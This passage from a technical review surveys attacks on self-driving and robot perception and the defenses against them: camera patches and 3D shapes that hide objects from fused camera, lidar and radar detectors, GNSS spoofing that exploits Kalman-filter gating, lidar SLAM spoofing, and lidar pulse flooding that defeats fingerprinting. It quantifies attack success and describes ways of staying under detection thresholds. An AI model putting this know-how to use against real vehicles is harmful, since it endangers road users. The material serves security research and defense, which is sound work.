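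RACF needs a lidar and, on this car, a separate server. Each cycle took about 49 ms, during which a car at 60 km/h would travel 0.8 m. The trials did not measure whether RACF causes needless braking or missed stops without an attack.

### Eight generations of attack and defense

None of these tests let attacker and defender keep responding to each other. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had AI coding agents do so for eight generations. In each generation, five agents wrote attack programs and one wrote a defense that had to work against all five. The agents then received the results and their opponents' code and revised their own programs. The attacks sent false messages inside the robot's software, so the experiment tests adaptation but provides little evidence about printed patches.

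In the driving test, a simulated car had to cover 60 m of empty road. It reached the goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and collided in 6. In the second generation, all five attacks stopped the car from finishing in time. The defender responded with a recovery driver, a program that bypassed the disrupted software and controlled the car directly. In the third generation, the car reached the goal in all five matches.

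The recovery driver worked at first because the attackers had seen only the previous generation's defense. Once they had the recovery driver's code, one attacker found that it gave up control whenever another program sent commands on the same channel, and crashed the car by sending such commands. Later attacks fed the recovery driver false lidar data or made it treat the car as already at the goal. Outside the third generation, the car reached the goal in only 13 of 35 matches.

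A second test used a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk 3 m. The defense caused no failures in eight walks without an attack. It saved 11 of the 90 walks under attacks that could stop an undefended robot. The defender repeatedly tightened its limits on plausible sensor readings, and some attackers responded by changing the readings slowly enough to stay within them.

Benaharon and colleagues ran the eight generations only once per robot, on one simple task each, and played each driving match once. Another run could produce different defenses and a different balance of wins. The team also never tested the eighth-generation defenses against attackers who had seen the defenses' code.

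## Combining camera, lidar and radar against deceptive objects

Many self-driving cars use sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is on the road. An emergency brake with its own radar instead keeps the radar's readings separate from the camera's. Fusion can work as a defense because the sensors detect objects in different ways, so an attacker would have to deceive all of them at once. Lidar times laser pulses and radar times radio waves, so a printed patch that hides a truck from the camera barely affects either.

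Fusion also improves performance when there is no attack, whereas most defenses reduce it. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared six detectors that combine camera and lidar with one that uses only cameras. Without an attack, the fused detectors had a mean average precision (average precision averaged over types of object) of 0.72 to 0.89, against 0.52 for the camera-only detector. The main drawback of fusion is that it needs extra sensors.

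Fusion as a defense depends on the assumptions that no single attack can reach all the sensors and that the system will rely on the right sensor when they disagree. Researchers have built attacks that break each assumption.

### Features, detections and votes

In feature-level fusion, one neural network turns each sensor's data into intermediate values, called features, and combines them before it detects objects. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a program merges the resulting lists of objects. For example, the program may treat a lidar bounding box and a camera bounding box as the same car if they overlap enough in the image. Voting is a simple form of decision-level fusion that counts how many sensors detect an obstacle.

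Joining features usually improves accuracy, because weak evidence from two sensors can add up to a detection. But training optimizes for accuracy on ordinary scenes, so the network may rely too heavily on whichever sensor helps most in those scenes. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) estimated how much seven fusion systems depend on each sensor. They varied properties of an object that mainly affect one sensor, such as its color for the camera, and measured how much the final detection confidence changed. The table gives each sensor's share of the effect in four of the systems.

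| System | What it joins | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | detections | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | features | 0.81 | 0.19 | not used |
| Radarnet | features | 0.90 | not used | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | features | not used | 0.77 | 0.23 |

### Fooling a fused detector through its camera

Cheng and colleagues tested whether an attacker can defeat feature-level fusion without interfering with the lidar. They optimized patches that changed only the camera images, then placed the patches on cars and other objects. The confidence score for the targeted object fell from 0.728 to 0.156 on average across the six fused detectors, and from 0.955 to 0.095 for the camera-only detector, so correct lidar data reduced the attack's effect only a little.

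A patch on the road also hid nearby objects from two of the detectors, both called BEVFusion but built by different teams. Mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353 in one and from 0.886 to 0.553 in the other. The remaining four detectors were unaffected. For a physical test, the researchers photographed pedestrians with and without a printed patch and inserted the photographs into recorded scenes with matching lidar data. The patch lowered the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217.

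In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, BEVFusion depends mostly on lidar, yet the camera patch cut the target's score by about 70% in both versions. An attack on one sensor can therefore be effective even when the model depends little on that sensor. The lidar had measured the object correctly, but the network had no rule for relying on lidar when the camera features were wrong.

### One shape that hides from camera and lidar

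*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) disproved the assumption that one attack cannot reach all the sensors. It introduced MSF-ADV, which uses the shape of a single object to mislead both the camera and the lidar. The attacker simulates how the object would appear to each sensor and adjusts its surface by a few centimeters until neither detector finds it.

The team attacked the detectors in Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that use decision-level fusion with fixed rules. The team had full access to the detectors. An attack counted as successful only if both the camera and lidar detectors missed the object, so no rule for merging their outputs could have recovered the object.

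In 100 recorded street scenes per object, the attack hid a traffic cone and a bench in every scene and a child's toy car in 91 to 97%, depending on the detectors. The detectors found the normal versions of all three in every scene. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so choosing the shape carefully matters far more than the amount of damage. Objects optimized for one pair of detectors also worked against other pairs about 75% of the time.

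The evidence from printed objects is more limited:

- A car with a real lidar drove around a printed cube 75 cm wide. The lidar detector found it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size.
- A camera and a lidar viewed a printed cone on a miniature road at about one-seventh scale. Both missed it at 18 of 20 positions, whereas the system found a normal cone at 19 of them.

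Cao and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in a simulator, where Apollo drove toward each cone at 30 km/h. It hit the attacker's cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone in all 100. They did not test a full-size object against both sensors on a moving car.

### Which independence fails

If a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of obstacles for unrelated reasons, both miss the same one in only

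0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of cases. This calculation is reasonable for sun glare, which dazzles the camera but has little effect on the lidar. It fails when one cause produces both misses. The camera and lidar work differently, but they observe the same surface, and both pass their data to neural networks that an attacker can optimize against. With the attacker's cone on the road, each detector's chance of missing it is close to 100%, and so is the chance that both do.

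Simple defenses helped only partly. Median smoothing, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighborhood, cut the attack's success rate on the cone from 100% to 66% without reducing detection of the normal cone. The attack had not been designed to overcome the smoothing, and Cao and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have bypassed similar filters before. Adding attacked examples to one camera detector's training data lowered the attack's success rate to 69% in a test with the bench.

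Cao and colleagues did not test feature-level fusion. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked two detectors that use it, with a simulated traffic cone whose colors and shape they could both change. These detectors combine the current lidar sweep with nine or ten earlier ones, so a cone designed to evade detection in only the current sweep would leave evidence in the others. The team therefore simulated how the cone would appear in every sweep, and reports that the attack suppressed detection in both systems.

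### Image features and false cars in the distance

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, examined which sensor's input causes the detection errors when an object affects both camera and lidar. They placed a simulated object on car roofs and optimized its shape and colors to hide the car carrying it. The detector, MMF, projects image features into 3D space and combines them with lidar features. In the table, an attack succeeds if MMF misses the car or reports a car that does not exist. The data came from XENITH, a collection of drives through North American cities.

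| What the object was optimized to corrupt | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random shape and colors) | 9.17% |
| Lidar features | 15.33% |
| Image features | 49.59% |
| Both | 49.76% |

Corrupting the lidar features as well added almost nothing. A detector that used only lidar failed in 32.60% of attacks, so adding the camera protected the system against attacks through the lidar but left it more vulnerable overall. On the smaller KITTI dataset, the fused and lidar-only detectors were about equally vulnerable, at 34.68% and 33.23%.

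Tu and colleagues then used adversarial training, retraining MMF while continually updating the object to fool it. They also added feature denoising, which averages each image feature with similar features elsewhere in the image, so isolated distortions have less effect.

| Version of MMF | Car hidden | Any attack success | Average precision, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.15% | 49.76% | 84.64% |
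| Adversarial training | 7.83% | 14.97% | about 0.5 points lower |
| Adversarial training and denoising | 3.57% | 10.82% | 83.97% |

The full defense prevented more than three-quarters of the otherwise successful attacks and lowered precision on clean data by 0.67 percentage points. JPEG compression, which requires much less computation, had almost no effect. Tu and colleagues warn that adversarial training may not protect against attacks unlike those used in training.

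False detections were harder to prevent, falling only from 11.77% to 7.53%. They often appeared far behind the object, because things far apart on the road can be next to each other in an image. If the system matches a lidar point with a pixel slightly to one side of the correct one, a distant patch of road can receive the image features of the object on the roof. Such mismatches are more likely because a camera takes its picture in an instant, while a lidar that turns ten times a second needs 0.1 seconds for a full sweep, during which a car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 m. More robust image features do not correct these mismatches.

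### Camera and radar: an uneven partnership

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) tested five systems that combine radar with a camera. Two detect objects and three estimate distances across the scene. The team disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded drives from nuScenes. The eight camera disturbances were three ordinary blurs, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar disturbances gave points the wrong distance, added false points or removed real ones.

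The table shows how performance changed relative to clean data. For the first two systems, the figures are changes in mean average precision, so a negative number is worse. For the other three, they are changes in average distance error, so a positive number is worse.

| System | Camera: strongest vertical blur | Radar: 70% of points removed | Radar: distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN (detection) | −25% | −3% | −8% |
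| RADIANT (detection) | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| RC-PDA (distance) | +175% | +4% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave (distance) | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN (distance) | +333% | +2% | +17% |

The true effect on the detectors may be worse than 25%. The team blurred images from only one of the six cameras on nuScenes cars, the front one, which matters most when a car is driving forward. CRN's precision leveled off at about 0.353 under several different blurs, which suggests that the front camera was by then contributing almost nothing and the remaining detections came from the other five.

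Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how these systems use radar. A nuScenes radar returns few points, so the systems take most of their information from the camera. The detectors typically find candidate objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match one. This removes most false radar points, but it also removes real echoes from cars the camera missed. The systems therefore seem robust to radar attacks largely because they ignore the radar, and for the same reason they cannot use it to make up for a failed camera. The same weakness could explain why cars running OpenPilot still crashed in simulation when it combined radar with an attacked camera.

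None of the disturbances were optimized against the systems, so a capable attacker could probably do more harm through either sensor.

### Measuring disagreement

Zhou, Wu and colleagues advise designers to estimate continuously how reliable each sensor is and to reduce an unreliable sensor's influence gradually, since even moderate blur did serious damage. One sign of trouble is a conflict between the camera's distance *d*_c and the radar's distance *d*_r, scaled by their uncertainties σ_c and σ_r:

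*e* = |*d*_c − *d*_r| / (σ_c + σ_r + ε),

where ε again prevents division by zero. Suppose the camera puts a car at 40 m with an uncertainty of 2 m, and the radar puts it at 25 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m. Then *e* is 15/2.5 = 6, a strong conflict. If the system tolerated values up to 3, an attacker could still shift the camera's distance by 7.5 m without exceeding the limit.

The formula also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Zhou, Wu and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier ones and checking which sensor departs from the prediction. If one sensor becomes unusable, the system would switch to the other. They have not built or tested this design. Like RACF's forecasts, it would depend on correct earlier readings.

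A third sensor makes it easier to choose which sensors to trust. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) describes a network trained to detect which of several sensors is inconsistent with the others. For each sensor, the system has a way of fusing features that leaves that sensor out, and it gives more weight to the version that excludes the inconsistent one. The method addresses attacks on a single sensor. If an object such as the MSF-ADV cone deceives both camera and lidar, the radar is the inconsistent sensor even though it is the only one that is right.

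### Voting with three sensors

A voting rule has the same problem, but its effect is easier to calculate. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss a real obstacle in 5% of frames and report a nonexistent one in 1%, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires reports from two sensors misses an obstacle at a rate of 3*m*² − 2*m*³, where *m* is the miss rate of one sensor. The table gives this rate and the others. A "blinded" sensor never reports the obstacle, and a "spoofed" sensor always reports a false one.

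| Situation | Any one sensor is enough | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, no attack | 0.01% | 0.73% | 14.3% |
| False report, no attack | 2.97% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| Missed, camera blinded | 0.25% | 9.75% | 100% |
| Missed, camera and lidar blinded | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| False report, one sensor spoofed | 100% | 1.99% | 0.01% |

Braking whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle is the safest rule against attacks that hide obstacles. But at 20 frames a second it produces over 2,100 false reports an hour even without an attack, and anyone who can spoof one sensor can stop the car. Requiring all three sensors to agree nearly eliminates false braking but lets an attacker hide an obstacle by blinding one of them. Requiring two of the three to agree is a good compromise as long as the attack reaches only one sensor, but if camera and lidar share a weakness, an attack that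 exploits it can make them outvote a correct radar.

The votes must also be for the same object. If a patch makes the camera place a car 15 m too far away, the system may treat the camera's car and the radar's car as two objects with one vote each. Neither reaches the threshold under a two-of-three rule, so the attacker only has to shift the camera's estimate of the car's position rather than hide the car.

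Zhu and colleagues tested the most cautious rule, under which detection by any one sensor is enough. In simulation, a printed object on a car's roof, designed to fool camera and lidar, reduced the camera's detection rate to 1% of scenes and the lidar's to 51%. The radar still detected the car in every scene, so the attack never succeeded. This is good evidence that adding a radar stops attacks that aren't designed to fool it, when its detection alone is enough.

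The team then designed an attack on all three sensors using small panels. The panels had a printed pattern to fool the camera and a metal surface to reflect radio waves away from the radar, and they were placed where they would disturb the lidar points. A radar has to ignore weak echoes to avoid constant false alarms from trees and lampposts, so the attacker only needs to weaken the car's echo enough for the radar to ignore it.

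On a real test car, two panels reduced the share of frames in which each sensor detected the car ahead:

| Sensor | Without panels | With panels |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| Any one of the three | not given | 10% |

Multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.96 × 0.93 × 1.00 = 89%, close to the observed 90%. The sensors' remaining errors may therefore have been independent from frame to frame, but independence does not help when the same panels make each sensor fail nearly all the time. A two-of-three rule would have detected the car in at most 4% of frames.

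Most of the remaining detections came too late. The system never detected the car beyond 15 m, and at 5 to 10 m it detected the car in 24% of frames. Apollo requires several detections within a short time before it treats an object as real. When Zhu and colleagues fed the recorded detections to Apollo's planner, the simulated self-driving car collided in both scenes, whereas without the panels it stopped 8 m short.

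Retraining the detectors to depend less on the panel positions that matter most reduced the attack's success rate in simulation from 94% to 50%. The retrained system still found every car when there was no attack, but Zhu and colleagues did not report whether it raised more false alarms.

Attackers can also defeat sensor voting by adding a false obstacle. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception and found that few examined fusion itself. In their own simulation, they coordinated an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar pulses, and the fused system reported an object that wasn't there. Because two sensors agreed, a two-of-three vote would also accept the object unless the lidar could distinguish the false pulses from its own.

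## Cross-checking position: FusionRipper and ISD-SLAM

A self-driving car also has to know its own position, often to within centimeters, because many systems keep to their lane by following a stored map. If the software places the car a meter too far right, the car steers a meter to the left and may leave the road, even if it detects every obstacle correctly. Combining position data from satellite signals, lidar and motion sensors limits the harm from forging one source, but the usual way of combining them can end up accepting the forged data and rejecting the correct data.

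### How a Kalman filter weighs each reading

A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of the car's position and a variance, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. In the prediction step, it moves the estimate forward using an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. These measurements are inexact, so the variance grows. The filter then corrects the prediction whenever it receives a position reading, called a fix. Fixes can come from the satellite receiver or from a program that matches lidar scans to a stored map.

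For the car's sideways position alone, let *x* be the predicted position with variance *P*, and *z* a fix with variance *R*. The difference *z* − *x* is the residual. The filter moves the estimate by a fraction of the residual, called the gain:

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*), new estimate = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*).

The gain is large when the prediction is uncertain or the fix is precise. Before using a fix, the filter applies a gate, which rejects the fix if its residual is too large for the expected variance, *P* + *R*. A three-sigma gate rejects fixes with residuals larger than 3√(*P* + *R*).

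Suppose *P* is 0.25 and *R* is 0.75 square meters. The gain is then 0.25, and the gate is 3 m from the estimate. A false fix just inside the gate moves the estimate 0.75 m. The gate moves with the estimate, so four such fixes in a row move the estimate 3 m in total. The fourth fix is 5.25 m from the car's true position, and the filter would have rejected it if it had come first. This assumes that the variance, which falls after each update, returns to 0.25 before the next.

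Honest fixes pull the estimate back. If they alternate with the false ones and have equal weight, each removes a quarter of the error:

| Pairs of fixes | Error after the false fix | Error after the honest fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 m | 0.56 m |
| 2 | 1.31 m | 0.98 m |
| 5 | 2.29 m | 1.72 m |
| 10 | 2.83 m | 2.12 m |
| Limit | 3 m | 2.25 m |

Near the limit, the honest fix differs from the estimate by almost 3 m, so a little noise can make the filter reject it. If the filter keeps rejecting honest fixes, nothing corrects the error. A narrower gate would slow the attack but wouldn't remove this problem, because the error before each honest fix always approaches the width of the gate.

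More frequent genuine fixes greatly reduce the error, which stays just below 1 m when there are five for every false one. But if the variance of the genuine fixes rises from 0.75 to 4.75 square meters, their gain drops to 0.05 and the error climbs to about 3.3 m.

### FusionRipper

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found such vulnerable moments in Baidu Apollo's Kalman filter. This filter receives one satellite fix and five lidar fixes a second, and has an error of about 5 cm in normal driving. They ran the filter on recorded sensor data and searched each ten-second window for the most damaging false satellite fixes.

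Fusion usually protected the car. In 76% of the windows from a four-minute drive, even the worst false GPS fixes could not shift the position estimate by 0.895 m, the distance needed to leave a local road. But in 14% of the windows, the error passed 2 m and grew exponentially because the filter had started to reject the lidar fixes. FusionRipper calls this the take-over effect, which occurred mainly when the filter's estimate and the lidar fixes were unusually uncertain. In a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 cm.

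An attacker outside the car cannot see how uncertain the filter is, so the FusionRipper attack begins with a small, constant false offset while the attacker follows the car. If the car drifts noticeably, the filter is probably uncertain, and the attacker quickly increases the offset.

The team tested FusionRipper on six recorded drives, one from Apollo and five from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset. The KAIST drives lacked the map that Apollo's lidar program needs, so the team supplied perfect lidar positions, which made the attack harder. With up to two minutes per attack and the best settings for each drive, FusionRipper shifted the position far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every drive, and in the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 30 seconds on average.

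These figures favor the attacker, because a real attacker could not try 180 combinations of settings on the same stretch of road. When the team chose the settings on four KAIST drives and tested them on the fifth, the success rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%. The timing of the spoofing mattered more than its strength. On the Apollo drive, the constant offset alone took the car off the road in 14.1% of attempts and the rapid increase alone did so in 10.1%, but the two together succeeded in 98%.

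Shen and colleagues fed the false positions directly into the software, so the results don't show how often a radio attack on a real receiver would succeed. In a simulator, a car running the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier and a stop sign.

In *The Ghost Navigator*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that acceleration and fast cruising also make the filter easier to mislead. An attack timed to those moments took the car off the road in 82.0% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for FusionRipper under the same simulated errors. The attacker doesn't need to follow the car and watch for drift. Zhang and colleagues also made a real test vehicle hit the curb at low speed, again by changing the data rather than transmitting false signals.

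### The lane check proposed against FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues discuss three kinds of countermeasure. A receiver can check for suspicious signal strength or direction, but advanced spoofers can evade this. Cryptographic protection of satellite signals requires changes to both satellites and receivers. More reliable lidar positioning would leave fewer uncertain moments, but the team thinks this needs a technical breakthrough. The most practical option is to compare the filter's position with an independent source, such as a camera that detects lane lines. The technology site Synced (2021) reported that the team had notified 29 companies, of which 17 were investigating and one was working on a fix.

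Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built the lane check and called it LD³. Twenty times a second, it calculates the car's distance from the lane center twice, once from the filter's position and once from the camera. If the two distances differ by *r* meters, it updates a running total,

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + |*r*| − 0.6),

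and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 0.1. A disagreement of 0.75 m triggers the alarm at once, whereas one of 0.62 m takes six readings, or 0.3 seconds. The car then stops in its lane. While it brakes, LD³ gives less weight to whichever source places the car farther from the lane center.

LD³ detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks on recorded drives without a false alarm. Its limits of 0.6 and 0.1 were chosen on those same drives, but it also made no errors on a separate 25 km drive at night. LD³ needs lane markings, which are missing at many intersections. This matters little against FusionRipper, because the attacker can't choose where the filter becomes uncertain. Only 0.8% of the attacks reached their goal on a stretch without markings.

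An attacker who knows the limits can hold an error of 0.6 m indefinitely without setting off the alarm. The team calculated that an attacker who could also exploit the camera's rare large errors would reach 1.14 m on local roads and 1.29 m on highways. The team considers this safe because both errors fall short of its attack goals of 1.3 m for local roads and 1.9 m for highways. But 1.14 m is more than the 0.895 m that took a car off a narrower local road in the FusionRipper study. In another test, a road patch that misled the lane detector did not push the car out of its lane while the car was stopping. Nobody has tested LD³ against an attack on the satellite signal and the lane detector at the same time.

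### ISD-SLAM: comparing lidar with motion sensors

Inertial dead reckoning is a more general check than lane lines, which don't show how far along the road the car is and don't exist in many places where robots work. It starts from a known position and adds up the movement measured by an IMU, often with sensors that count wheel turns. Laser pulses and false radio signals don't affect these sensors.

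*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on lidar SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) and a defense that uses dead reckoning. A SLAM program builds a map while working out the lidar's position, mainly by matching each scan to earlier ones. The attack, also called D-SLAMSpoof, uses false laser pulses to create a wall that seems to move, and the program mistakes some of the wall's movement for the lidar's. In simulation, the attack caused an error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials across three SLAM programs, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. Two of the three programs already combine lidar with inertial data from an IMU, but this did not reliably protect them.

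The defense, ISD-SLAM, keeps dead reckoning separate and compares it with the SLAM result. It calculates

*D* = *w*₁ × direction error + *w*₂ × speed error,

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. The direction error measures how far the two estimates disagree about which way the vehicle is moving, and the speed error is the difference between their speeds. If *D* exceeds a threshold, ISD-SLAM discards the SLAM position and relies on dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

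In simulated attacks on two test routes, 96% of ISD-SLAM's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 97% of the spoofing errors (its recall). Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half the samples were attacked, ISD-SLAM raised false alarms on about 4% of the clean ones, far too many for everyday driving. Nagata and colleagues don't report the share of samples that were attacked or a false-alarm rate for drives without an attack.

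The ISD-SLAM paper shows the effect on drift only as a graph. During an attack, the position error rises sharply without the defense and much less with it. The restart may introduce another error, because ISD-SLAM assumes constant velocity when it joins the two paths. If a vehicle traveling at 10 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² for three seconds during the gap, this assumption places it 9 m too far ahead.

The weights and threshold are also hard to choose. Nagata and colleagues optimized them in simulation on one set of routes, and the same values worked on two others, but they acknowledge that good weights are difficult to find when the route isn't known in advance. A rough road or slipping wheels could make the two estimates disagree without an attack, and loosening the threshold to allow for this would let more attacks through.

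Nagata and colleagues tested ISD-SLAM only in simulation and not against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew the detection threshold could try to make the lidar position estimate drift slowly enough to stay below it. If ISD-SLAM tolerated a speed error of 0.2 m/s, the estimate could drift 12 m in a minute. It isn't clear that an attacker could control the drift so finely, since D-SLAMSpoof works by causing large mismatches between scans. Lidars that vary their pulses to resist spoofing would make both D-SLAMSpoof and a slow-drift attack harder.

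### How long dead reckoning can stand alone

Dead reckoning accumulates every small error. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 m/s² too high, the position error after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.05 × *t*², which is 2.5 m after ten seconds and 90 m after a minute. Wheel sensors slow this growth but don't correct the direction of travel. A heading error of 1° moves the estimate sideways by 1.7 m for every 100 m driven. At 60 km/h, the sideways error reaches 0.29 m in about one second. Nagata and colleagues cite that distance as enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

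Predicting a car's motion from a mathematical model can be even less accurate. Shen and colleagues tested SAVIOR, a defense for drones and small robots that uses such a model to check positions from satellite navigation. On a drive with many turns, the model was off by an average of 1.08 m within one second, and SAVIOR detected attacks only slightly better than chance. An IMU should do better because it measures the turns that the model has to predict, but it still needs regular corrections from another source.

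This drift makes it hard to choose how long to compare the two estimates when detecting an attack. Over a fraction of a second, dead reckoning is accurate, but a slow attack changes the position too little to notice. Over a minute, the attack changes it enough to notice, but normal drift is also noticeable. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) addresses this by training a network to follow how the disagreement between satellite and onboard motion data develops, since each satellite fix may look plausible by itself.

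Even a perfect motion sensor measures only changes in position. If an attacker shifts the satellite track 3 m to the left and then keeps it parallel to the real one, both tracks show the same movement from then on. A sideways drift of only 5 cm a second produces that offset in a minute. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) also warns that a false track can evade such checks if it fits the vehicle's motion and the road network.

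Dead reckoning can therefore replace a distrusted position only briefly, and even an emergency stop may take too long. LD³ detected attacks on highways at an average speed of about 27 m/s. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes almost seven seconds and 93 m. A heading error of 1° would put the car 1.6 m to one side by the time it stopped. A car in that test touched the lane line at roughly 0.7 m, and staying within that distance would require a heading accurate to about 0.4°.

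## Authenticating lidar pulses

A vehicle that stops trusting its lidar can rely on dead reckoning only briefly, so it is better to keep false laser pulses out of the measurements. Lidar makers vary when the laser fires, and some give the pulses a pattern that the receiver can check. They introduced both features to stop lidars on neighboring cars from interfering with each other. It was unclear how well these features stop a deliberate attacker until researchers tested them.

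### Why a lidar can't recognize its own echo

Most car lidars calculate distance from a pulse's time of flight:

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 0.3 m per nanosecond. An echo that returns after 200 ns comes from a surface 30 m away, and a timing error of 1 ns shifts the distance by 15 cm.

A lidar receiver can't distinguish an echo from any other pulse of the right wavelength that arrives during its detection window, and the lidar usually keeps only the strongest pulse it receives. An attacker's direct beam is easily stronger than the light that a distant car scatters back. If a false pulse arrives 100 ns after the lidar fires, the lidar reports a surface 15 m away, whatever is really there.

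Attackers can use this to inject false objects or remove real ones. To inject a car, they must time many pulses precisely enough that the resulting points form its shape. To remove a pedestrian, they only need to flood the receiver with pulses, so that most measurements pick up a false one at a random moment. The points that should outline the pedestrian then scatter over random distances, and the detector misses the pedestrian.

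### Random firing times

Older lidars fire at fixed intervals, so an attacker can predict the next pulse and time a false one to match. If the lidar fires a random time Δ*t* earlier or later than predicted, the false point moves by *c*Δ*t*/2. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured this effect on five lidars with random timing. The standard deviation of the error ranged from 1.5 m to 110 m across the models.

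Random timing needs no extra light and doesn't shorten the lidar's range. But it gives little protection against flooding, which works no matter when the lidar fires.

### Injection and removal on nine lidars

The study, presented at a security conference in 2024, covered nine commercial lidars, three older and six newer. Five of the newer models use random timing. The sixth, the Hesai XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting, a code that lets the receiver check whether a pulse came from the same lidar. The XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and appears to vary the interval between them, so it can reject pairs with the wrong interval.

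The table gives results for six of the lidars under attack, as a share of the points within the attacked angle. The removal figures are for flooding.

| Lidar | Protection | False points injected | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 98.5% | 78.1% |
| VLP-32c | none | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Helios | random timing | 19.4% | 24.8% |
| Horizon | random timing | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| L515 | random timing | 0.1% | 91.3% |
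| XT32 | fingerprinting | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The Helios figures are low mainly because this lidar also scans far above and below the attacked area. In the middle of its view, where cars and pedestrians appear, flooding removed about as many points as it did on the other lidars without fingerprinting.

The injection figures include false points regardless of where they landed. The VLP-16 was the only lidar on which the team could draw a shape of their choice, such as a car, with more than 6,000 points. Earlier studies had tested the VLP-16 almost exclusively, so their results are weak evidence about injection on newer lidars.

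To test whether a scattered false car would still fool a detector, the team added the measured timing errors to simulated attacks. Without random timing, the false car fooled five detectors trained on the KITTI driving data in 80 to 100% of scenes. With random timing, the averages fell to between 16 and 34%. The training data mattered more than the type of detector. One detector trained on nuScenes detected the false car every time, however widely its points were scattered, while the version used in Baidu Apollo did so in 10% of cases.

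Fingerprinting lowered the injection attack's success rate by only 3% on average, because about 100 false points still got through by chance and many detectors accept that few points as a car. It worked much better against removal, because a car that loses 100 points out of thousands is still easy to recognize. In a driving simulator, Apollo approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. When flooding began at least 18 m from the car, Apollo crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios, but it never crashed with the XT32.

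The detectors that recognized a car from very few points were the hardest to blind but the easiest to fool with a false car, so making a detector more or less sensitive can't solve both problems. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues reported their findings to seven lidar suppliers and three self-driving companies, and five of the ten were investigating.

### How more pulses defeat an interval code

The XT32 withstood flooding because few false pulses happened to have the right spacing. An attacker can improve the odds by sending more of them. Suppose false pulses arrive at random, on average λ per microsecond, and the receiver accepts a second pulse that comes within a tolerance τ of the expected moment. After a false first pulse, the chance that another false pulse completes the pair is

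1 − exp(−2λτ).

If τ is 10 ns and 5 false pulses arrive per microsecond, they match 9.5% of the time. With 25 times as many pulses, they match 92% of the time. These numbers are illustrative because manufacturers don't publish their tolerances. A receiver that tries several first pulses per measurement also gives the attacker several chances. A tolerance of 1 ns would cut the 92% to 22%, but noise could then make the lidar reject some of its own echoes.

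The earlier attack was limited because lasers overheat and weaken when they fire faster. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), avoided this with an adaptive attack that sends pulses only while the lidar scans the target. This allowed a pulse rate more than 25 times as high.

The team first tested the attack on stationary lidars with fingerprinting, over an area 20° wide and 16° high. Ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points. The adaptive attack removed 96% on the XT32 and 100% on another Hesai model, the AT128. Outdoors, it hid a real car 12 m from the XT32, and Apollo's detector missed the car 98% of the time over 15 seconds. The XT32's perfect record in the earlier driving simulation therefore held only against an attack that was not adapted to its code.

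### Trials at 60 km/h

The same team then tested both attacks on a private road, where a car with a roof-mounted lidar drove toward a pedestrian standing beside the lane. They tried ordinary flooding on the Horizon, which lacks fingerprinting, and the adaptive attack on the AT128, which has it. A person drove the car, so the trials measured whether the detector missed the pedestrian, not whether the car would have crashed. The table gives the results at 60 km/h and the detection rate without an attack.

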